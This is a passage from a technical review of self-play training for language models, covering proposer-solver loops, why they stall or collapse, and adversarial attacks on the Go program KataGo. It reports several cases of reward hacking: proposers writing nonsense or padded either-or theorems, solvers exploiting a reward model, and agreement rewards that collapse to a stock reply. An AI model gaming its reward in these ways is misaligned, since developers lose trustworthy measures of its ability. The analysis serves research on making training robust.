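Imitating a larger model produced more than half of the gain for both Qwen base models, without any competition during their own training. They may have picked up some of the larger model's reasoning along with its moves. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 ordinary mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play did. Adding self-play afterwards brought it to 48.1, though that model also trained for longer. Liu and colleagues also cite ViGaL, which improved at mathematics after single-player training on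 visual games. Games seem to provide useful practice without labelled problems, but an opponent may not be essential.

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared habits of reasoning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label winning poker games and mathematics solutions. By its labels, 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions from late in training used case-by-case analysis. This is weak evidence of transfer, since mathematics often calls for separate cases.

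The game results show that the choice of opponent affects how well win rates measure progress. Throughout training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of matches against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so this win rate was a poor measure of its progress. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the fully trained Qwen3-4B won 47% of matches across the three training games, up from 18% before training. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 49%.

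Even an outside opponent can fail to reveal how much models differ in skill. Liu and colleagues used Pig Dice, a push-your-luck game, to test models that had each been trained on a single other game. The poker specialist won 91.7% of its games against the other specialists and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%, yet both beat Gemini about 99% of the time.

### A proposer that wants the solver to fail

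Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, turned instruction-following into a zero-sum game. One Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model, from Meta, writes requests as proposer and answers them as solver. A separate reward model scores each answer, and the two roles pull the score in opposite directions:

min over proposers, max over solvers, of E[R(q, a)],

where q is the request, a the answer and R the score. The solver answers each request several times. If V(q) is the average score, the proposer's reward is −V(q).

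Absolute Zero and R-Zero give the proposer no reward for a task on which the solver's attempts all fail or all disagree. In Kuba and colleagues' game, such a task can earn the highest reward, so the proposer has an incentive to write requests that no answer could satisfy. A penalty for drifting away from the original model discourages meaningless strings, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". The solver also learned to exploit an older reward model by answering most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful.

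Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. The original model grades each exchange from 0 to 7, with two points for a clear request and five for a clear and useful answer. Both roles gain from a high grade, and the proposer's reward becomes −V(q) + V_Q(q), where V_Q(q) is the average grade. The proposer now loses most of these points if it writes a nonsensical request, but it can earn them with a clear, difficult one that still lowers V(q). They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the two roles now share part of their reward, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

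They tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's. Ties count separately, so an unchanged model would win about a third of the comparisons. Self-play won 40.6% of them with the quality score and 40.1% without it, while GRPO on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. When self-play started from the GRPO model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the quality score and fell to 40.0% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of the differences between methods could be noise, but the improvement over the original model is much clearer.

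"Data-free" means the method needs no set of requests, but human preferences still enter through the reward model. Kuba and colleagues accept that this model's judgement limits what the solver can learn. With the older reward model, higher rewards in training did not lead to better AlpacaEval scores. The 2026 conference abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports gains in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked exactly.

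### How superhuman Go programs lose

Go is a much harder test of whether a program's strength against copies of itself carries over to other opponents. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play as AlphaZero did and plays far above human level. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used the program's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

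The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the adversary, which makes a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as skill increases. The weakness is simple enough that a Go expert on the team learned to exploit it from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

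In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained version won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried defences of their own. The table combines both groups' results with one from *Beyond the Board* for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. Visits are the positions KataGo examines before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

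| KataGo network | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Practice on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Practice on attack positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
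| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows show that practice against known attacks left KataGo open to new ones. After the nine rounds, the final network beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the network, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The rows don't show whether the defences improved over time, because the researchers retrained the adversary for each defended network. Still, Wang and colleagues found that each increase in the adversary's win rate took more computing against a defended network, and suggested that much more practice might make attacks take too much computing to be practical.

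KataGo's type of neural network doesn't seem to be what makes it vulnerable. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program built on a different type, a vision transformer, that lost to the same attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that faces only an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way has little reason to explore. They inferred this by ruling out an alternative and did not test it directly. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but would take more compute.

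Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kuba and colleagues trained adversaries against their language models, so their results don't show how exploitable those models are. A respectable record against Gemini doesn't rule out exploitable weaknesses, since KataGo had an excellent record against everyone before someone trained an opponent that could beat it.

### The same move every time

A copy is a less useful opponent if it keeps making the same moves. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured how much Qwen3-8B varied its moves in four versions of tic-tac-toe. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game and calculated the entropy of the choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same move. Writing out its reasoning first made the model's choices less varied in 21 of 24 comparisons, but improved its accuracy substantially only in ordinary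 tic-tac-toe.

Better play naturally rules out some moves, so Sha and colleagues worked out how much variety is possible at a given accuracy. If k of n legal moves are optimal and the model picks an optimal one with probability p, the highest possible entropy in bits is

H_max = h(p) + p·log₂k + (1 − p)·log₂(n − k),

where h(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). With six legal moves, three of them optimal, a perfect player can still have an entropy of log₂3, or 1.58 bits, by choosing evenly among the three.

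Fine-tuning on a single optimal move per position pushed the model's entropy far below this limit, mostly in the first few passes through the data and before its accuracy was high. The measured gap is somewhat too large because eight samples underestimate entropy. An even choice among six moves has a true entropy of 2.58 bits but would measure about 2.04 on average. This bias can't explain the drop during training, since every version of the model had the same number of samples. Fine-tuning on all the optimal moves preserved much more variety, and combining it with written reasoning kept accuracy competitive.

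Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on moves from a solver rather than through self-play, so their results don't establish that self-play narrows a model's choices in the same way. If it does, the consequences could be worse, because a model in self-play also generates the positions it learns from.

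## Why does self-play stall or collapse?

Self-play can undo its gains if it runs long enough. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds, while most earlier experiments had stopped after three to five. Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

Other systems stop improving without getting worse. Researchers have found three main causes. The proposer may learn to write tasks that earn its reward but do little to improve the solver. Faulty tasks, such as questions with no right answer, may enter the training pool. Or the solver may become so predictable that the proposer's reward carries no information.

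### Theorems that are hard for the wrong reason

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that already specialised in Lean. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, repeats these steps:

1. The solver attempts every theorem on the list eight times.
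2. For each theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler one that should help with it.
3. The solver attempts the new theorems, and Lean checks the proofs.
4. A third role, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the solver and the proposer, which are separate copies of the model.

The proposer's reward is R_solve × R_guide. The first factor is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, but it is 0 for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide rates relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives a redundancy mark of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. These combine as

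R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

with a score of 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises gets 6 out of a possible 8. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards. An equally relevant theorem whose conclusion strings together several unrelated alternatives earns nothing.

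Without the Guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the theorems on the list. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This proposer gave the solver many more theorems that it could prove and train on, but the solver then proved fewer theorems on the list. A long string of alternatives probably makes a theorem awkward to prove without requiring any new idea, so adding one is an easy way to earn a reward for difficulty.

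To compare the methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of listed theorems that the solver had proved at least once:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts so far, R_0 is the starting share, A is the ceiling, and C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness. The ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide, which is 7% higher than for reinforcement learning alone, and 65.5% without the Guide. When they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both ceilings are that uncertain, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Better evidence for the Guide is that the full system stayed ahead throughout the run.

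Most of the improvement came from showing the proposer the unproved theorems. With both these theorems and the Guide removed, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone. Freezing the proposer worked better than removing both, but worse than training it, because the solver soon mastered the problems a frozen proposer could write. In Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, rewarding the proposer for difficulty added little. Bailey and colleagues trained for much longer than most earlier studies did, which may be why training the proposer mattered more in their experiments.

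After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved in four attempts at each. But by then the smaller model had attempted each theorem more than a thousand times, and one success counted as proving it. It had also trained on these theorems, so the comparison doesn't establish that it is better at proving theorems in general.

After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The final instructions explicitly penalise unrelated either-or clauses. The experiment shows that a model can enforce a rule about bad tasks, but not that it would spot a new kind of bad task unaided. The Guide also needs a target theorem to judge relevance, so the method suits a fixed list of problems better than open-ended training.

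The near-copies in *CompassPlay* came from a different weakness. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, so a renamed copy was a safe choice. A copy of an unproved theorem would usually earn nothing, because the solver can't prove it. To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the proposed theorem and the one the proposer saw, and is 1 for an exact copy. In a single run with this change, the solver matched the number of theorems proved in 150 iterations with a difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

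A rising reward does not mean that the tasks are still useful. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes nine iterations of a system similar to Absolute Zero, in which rewards tended to rise while a measure of how much learnable structure the tasks contained remained unstable.

### What happens when faulty tasks get in?

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues tested how much the data gate matters. A single Qwen3-4B model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. The gate let a program into the training pool only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, any proposal in a readable format got in.

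The solver's reward was either a check against Python's output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged either by Python's output or by the output that the proposer itself had claimed. The researchers also repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which a valid program always returns a single integer. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the integer language. After training it was:

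| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Integer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

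With the gate on, the model learned Python under every reward tested. Without the gate, all four Python runs ended below 0.01, even when both rewards used the true output.

Agreement rewards fail here because they are highest on tasks with no definite answer. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a sound program are right and the other 8 all differ. Each right answer gets a reward of 8/16 = 0.5, and each wrong one gets 1/16. Now suppose the program prints items in an order that changes from run to run. The solver cannot calculate the right output, so it may fall back on a stock reply, such as an empty list. If all 16 answers are that reply, each gets a reward of 1.

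Training then favours the stock reply, and the model can start giving it for sound programs too, as happened with majority-vote training. Once all 16 answers agree, GRPO has no training signal to correct the model. In both Python runs with agreement rewards and no gate, the reward was close to 1 and accuracy close to 0 within about 200 steps.

Solvers rewarded for the true output failed for another reason. Their pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how Python displays decimals, so the check no longer distinguished good reasoning from bad. Valid programs in the integer language can't have this fault, and solvers with the same reward stayed close to their starting accuracy in that language. That test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains with the gate on are less certain.

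More surprisingly, of the two ungated Python runs with agreement rewards, the one with a truth-checked proposer, judged by Python's output, reached the stock-reply stage first, though with one run per setting the difference could be chance. Pu and colleagues argue that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, so the solver's answers converge quickly, and that without a check on the answers they can converge on a wrong one. This fits poorly with their other claim, that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on. In the integer language, however, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

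### How much leakage is too much?

Pu and colleagues next let each faulty program through the gate with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They used agreement rewards and a proposer judged by its own claims. At a leak rate of 0.05, accuracy on output prediction was 0.668, almost the same as the 0.674 without leaks, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at 0.40.

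An average over several types of task hid this collapse. At a leak rate of 0.40, the average was 0.329, slightly above the untrained model's 0.313, and it fell below that starting value only at a leak rate of 0.70. But training with no leaks raised the average to 0.619, so at 0.40 nearly all of the benefit of training had disappeared.

The share of faulty tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are faulty. At a leak rate of 0.40, 29% of admitted tasks are faulty if half of the proposals are, and 78% are faulty if 90% of the proposals are. A proposer that learns from a contaminated pool may write more faulty programs, which contaminates the pool further. Pu and colleagues think this feedback explains why self-play tolerates less noise than training on a fixed set of tasks.

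Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a leak rate of 0.05. Its accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate. Yet the run with the same leak rate from the start did almost as well as the run without leaks. Either late leaks are more harmful than early ones, or results vary a lot between runs. The researchers report no repeated runs, and they tested only one 4B model on two narrow tasks. The fall from 0.14 to below 0.01 in all four ungated Python runs is hard to attribute to chance, but the exact threshold and the differences between rewards with the gate on are much less certain.

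### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more for stability than how the rewards score it. The theorem-proving experiments show that a filter isn't enough for progress. Lean accepts only valid proofs, and the proposer earned nothing for theorems that the solver never proved, so those experiments effectively had a strict filter from the start. The proposer's theorems still degenerated until the Guide changed the proposer's reward. A filter can exclude tasks with no reliable answer, but the sound tasks that remain may not be worth practising.

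Without a gate, the model lost nearly all of its ability at the task, while removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling by less than two points. A developer with neither should therefore probably build the gate first. Pu and colleagues describe the Guide and the gate as compatible.

R-Zero also filters its questions, but by how much the solver's answers agree, which can lower the share of valid questions. Li, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check questions for missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, it was 27.6%. An ambiguous question can easily produce the partial agreement that the filter selects for.

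One experiment tested whether invalid questions do harm by training Qwen3-4B on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The final mathematics average was 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.2, so leaving the invalid questions in eliminated nearly all of the gain.

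R-Quest first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, if the solver judges a question invalid in more than half of its responses, the system keeps the question out of the pool and reduces the proposer's reward. From the fourth round to the tenth, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid, and the mathematics average reached 51.9 in the tenth round. A version without the validity check collapsed late in training. Because the check changes both the filter and the reward, the experiment doesn't show which matters more, but it does support checking questions for validity instead of relying on agreement.

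### When the solver becomes too predictable

Self-play can also stall when the solver's attempts at a task don't vary. If the solver writes the same proof every time it attempts a theorem, it will succeed either every time or never, and most proposer rewards are zero in both cases. The proposer then can't learn which tasks are close to the solver's level, even if the solver's average accuracy is good.

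Self-play stalled when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, solve rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The solver's final ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO without self-play.

Bailey and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on successful proofs of theorems with a solve rate of at most one half, so that the solver didn't practise proofs it already found easy. Entropy stayed stable, and the proposer learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates. The researchers hypothesise that these new theorems helped keep the solver's output varied, which in turn gave the proposer a more informative reward. They add that CISPO might also work with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

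Entropy loss also occurs without self-play. Dineen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary school mathematics problems with GRPO, and its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 in 100 steps. Self-play doesn't always cause entropy loss, either. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), which trains on coding problems, the proposer's entropy rose gradually and the solver's stayed stable.

Adding randomness works better for preventing collapse than for reversing it. Hwang and Hwang do not claim that their exploration bonus can repair a model that has already collapsed. High entropy also doesn't guarantee varied tasks, since a proposer can word the same problem in many ways.

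### The same question in different words

R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. The penalty ignored earlier rounds, so the proposer could reuse questions from them. It could also repeat a problem in different words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can require the same equations but share few words.

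R-Zero's training questions were very repetitive by the fifth round. When GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 200 of them by underlying task, the three largest types made up 59.5%. R-Zero penalizes each question in proportion to the size of its cluster, but its clustering method split the largest type into 22 clusters. If the split were even, each question's penalty would be 1/22 of what it should be.

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured the same narrowing by topic, dividing competition mathematics into 128 clusters and counting how many each proposer's questions covered. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, but R-Zero's covered only 65. One cluster contained 951 questions, nearly all about when one polynomial is divisible by another.

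A proposer can lose most of its diversity very early in training. In the R-Zero runs of Dineen and colleagues, the proposer's entropy and the variety of its questions settled at low levels after the second iteration, but measures based on wording stayed flat and did not detect the change. A developer who waits for visible repetition may therefore act too late.

### How well do the repairs work?

Dineen and colleagues proposed vocabulary dropout, which bans a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and changes the banned part with every batch. The ban often blocks a frequently used template, so the proposer has to write questions another way. It applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

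R-Diverse compares questions by the method needed to solve them rather than by their wording. A coding model turns each question into a short program without the story details, and R-Diverse penalises similarity between that program and the programs for all earlier questions. It also mixes older questions back into the solver's training.

Mishra's system, Prism, rewards questions on neglected topics. It multiplies the difficulty reward by

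1 + λ·exp(−n_c/n̄),

where n_c is the recent number of questions in the same topic cluster, n̄ is the average over clusters, and λ is the strength of the bonus. With λ = 5, a question in an unused cluster earns up to 6 times the difficulty reward, and one in an averagely used cluster earns 2.8 times as much.

R-Quest has a simpler novelty check. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and any match cancels the proposer's reward. A question passes about 43% of the time if 10% of the batch is of the same type as it, and about 6% of the time if 30% is.

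The table shows how far each repair raised mathematics scores above R-Zero's in the same study. OCNR is another method that rewards novel questions.

| Repair | Model size | Difference from R-Zero, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% banned | 8B | +4.4 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% banned | 4B | −1.8 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% banned | 8B | +1.7 |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% banned | 4B | +1.0 |
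| R-Diverse | 8B | +1.8 |
| R-Diverse | 4B | +3.5 |
| R-Diverse, rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues | 4B | +0.7 |
| OCNR, rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues | 4B | +0.5 |
| Prism, on MATH-500 only | 4B | +1.4 |
| R-Quest, best round of each | 4B | +2.8 |
| R-Quest, after ten rounds | 4B | +17.3 |

Vocabulary dropout has the most careful evidence, with three runs per setting and scores from the final iteration. Its 4.4-point gain is about two and a half standard errors if the errors on the six benchmarks are independent. But the same setting hurt the smaller model, and a developer would need labelled tests to choose the dropout strength. Greater variety may not fully explain the gain, since the 8B proposer with dropout also supplied about twice as many correct problems at a suitable difficulty.

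Dineen and colleagues then tested the questions outside the self-play loop. They kept only those whose answers an external model confirmed, and trained fresh 4B models on them. The model trained on questions from the dropout run averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on questions from ordinary R-Zero. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on the noisy rewards inside the loop.

R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero at 4B shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7 when Li, Huang and colleagues, a rival group, reran it while comparing both systems with R-Quest. R-Zero's score was almost identical in the two studies, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the difference. Developers may tune their own method more carefully than their competitors'.

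The evidence for Prism is weaker. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points, which is more than the 1.4-point gain. Two of the three other values of λ that Mishra tried scored below R-Zero. He says he reran R-Zero, but on five of seven benchmarks his figures for it match those in the R-Diverse paper to two decimal places, so the two methods may not have been run under the same conditions. Prism did broaden the range of questions, from 65 clusters to 107, but Mishra used the same clusters, built from the MATH training set, both to compute the reward and to measure the breadth.

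R-Quest leads R-Zero by 17.3 points after ten rounds, mostly because R-Zero collapses. If each system stops at its best round, the lead is 2.8 points. Removing only the novelty check lowered R-Quest's best score within five rounds from 51.6 to 51.0, while removing only the validity check lowered it to 50.3. A stricter novelty check, which compared each question with sixteen others, made the questions more varied but the solver worse, perhaps because it also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

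### Running out of usable tasks

A loop can also stall when its pool contains no faulty tasks. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, with the gate on and rewards checked against the truth, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in the corresponding run with agreement rewards, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one new task per step, given the 128 proposals per step that the settings imply.

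By then, most proposals failed because their difficulty no longer suited the solver, not because their code was faulty. Loosening the gate didn't increase the share of usable tasks until training had collapsed. Similarly, only 6.4% of R-Zero's fifth-iteration questions at 8B were at a suitable difficulty, and vocabulary dropout raised this to 17.6%. Pu and colleagues suggest planning the sequence of tasks more deliberately, or occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

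## How much of a reported gain is new ability?

Self-play usually raises benchmark scores before it stalls, but a higher score can have three explanations. The model may solve problems that were previously beyond it. It may have become more reliable on problems that it already solved now and then, which is what sharpening would produce. Or the gain may be an artefact, because test questions leaked into the training data, because the evaluation understated the untrained model's ability, or because of chance. The explanations predict different results:

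| Explanation | Pass@1 | Pass@k at large k | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | Rises | Rises | Gain remains |
| Sharpening | Rises | Stays flat or falls | Gain remains |
| Contamination | Rises | Changes little, since the untrained model can also recall answers | Gain shrinks or disappears |
| Understated baseline | Rises | May rise | Gain remains until someone fixes the baseline |
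| Chance | Rises | Could go either way | Gain disappears |

The cutoff for "large k", meaning many attempts per problem, is partly a matter of choice. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve any problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, accept this and ask what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from one in a million to one in ten, the ability is new for practical purposes, even though training has only moved probability around. The untrained model would have needed about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success.

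### Self-training on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-generated labels with true ones on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from what they say. Suppose A says that B is a liar, and B says that they are both truthful. Then B must be lying and A must be truthful. A computer generates the puzzles and their answers, so contamination is less of a concern. Adding people makes the puzzles harder.

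The experiments tested self-generated reward rather than self-play, because they had no proposer. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, wrote eight solutions to each training puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution became a good example if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct" and a bad example if at least 60% were "incorrect". The system discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the good examples. The comparison runs used the true answers instead of the verdicts.

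Unless otherwise noted in the table, the model trained on puzzles with two or three people. The test puzzles had two to eight people. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Training of the 4B model | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | 52.6 (true labels in the third round only) |
| One round, then one on puzzles with four or five people | 44.8 | 53.3 |

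Qi and colleagues put the gap between training on the model's own labels and training on true labels at about 8 to 13 points. The 13-point figure compares one round of self-training with two stages of training on true labels. When the training stages match, the gap is 5.9 points for one round and 8.5 for two stages. In both matched comparisons, the model's own labels produced about 62% of the gain that true labels did.

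Even this may slightly overstate the gain, because each self-training figure comes from the best of several thresholds for accepting a verdict. The two-stage result ranged from 40.1% to 44.8% depending on the threshold, and a developer would need some labelled puzzles to find the best one.

True labels mattered most in the second stage. A model that trained on its own labels first and true labels second scored 53.3%, the same as one trained on true labels throughout. In the reverse order, the best score was 48.0%. If this result holds more widely, a developer with few true labels should save them for the harder problems.

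Self-criticism helped the larger models. In this version, the model criticises and revises its solutions, and a pair enters training when the model judges the original wrong and the revision right. The 4B model reached 42.2% this way. The 12B model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, which is 87% of the gain it made with true labels, where it reached 53.6%. But the comparison used only one round of true labels. A second stage added nearly seven points for the 4B model, so it might also have widened the gap between self-criticism and true labels for the 12B model.

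In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers but also spoiled 12 right ones. The 1B model spoiled almost as many as it corrected, and its score stayed at 7.8%. Self-training was also much less effective with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than with Gemma. Qwen's score rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when it was trained with true labels. That is 16% of the gain from true labels, so the 62% for Gemma may not carry over to other model families.

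Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly sharpens existing abilities. Over three rounds, the 4B model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, where the model trained on a different set of problems, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%.

However, pass@32 is a weak test of new ability on these puzzles, because a model can guess the answers. A puzzle with n people has only 2^n possible answers. Thirty-two random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time for a three-person puzzle and 64% of the time for a five-person puzzle. Averaged over two to eight people, the figure is about 60%, not far below the model's 78%. Answers to MATH-500 are harder to guess, but a model that starts at 94% has little room to improve. The results fit sharpening, but new abilities could have gone unnoticed on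 either test.

### Can an untrained model catch up with enough attempts?

The larger dispute about new ability concerns ordinary RLVR, which uses human-written problems with known correct answers. It is relevant to self-play because the solver usually learns by the same kind of update. Yue and colleagues, including Andrew Zhao, first author of *Absolute Zero*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

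*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, which suggests that a model can learn new reasoning from a teacher.

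The untrained model might get many of the successes that come only after many attempts by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found similar trends in coding, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

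The claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the untrained model has weaker support. It rests partly on the probability the untrained model assigns to the trained model's solutions, which was measured on only two AIME problems.

*ProRL* (2025) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared the ProRL model and three others with the models they started from, using 1,060 competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt. A positive difference means the trained model did better.

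| Trained model | Difference at 1 attempt | Difference at 128 attempts | Statistically clear reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

On competition mathematics, ProRL's long training did not prevent the reversal, though its loss at 128 attempts is much smaller than its gain at one attempt. Neither 7B model shows a clear reversal, so the pattern isn't universal. But if training had added many new abilities, we would expect a sizeable gain at 128 attempts, and neither 7B model shows one.

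Yang also retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves visibly crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one reversal was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. This doesn't refute the original claim, because a test with 1,000 problems often misses a real reversal of one or two points.

The limit on response length can determine whether a reversal appears. DeepScaleR showed no reversal at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the untrained model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts and the trained one in 12.2%, and an unfinished attempt usually counts as wrong. With a tight limit, a trained model can therefore appear to have gained new ability when it has only learned to write less.

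### Some problems gained, others lost

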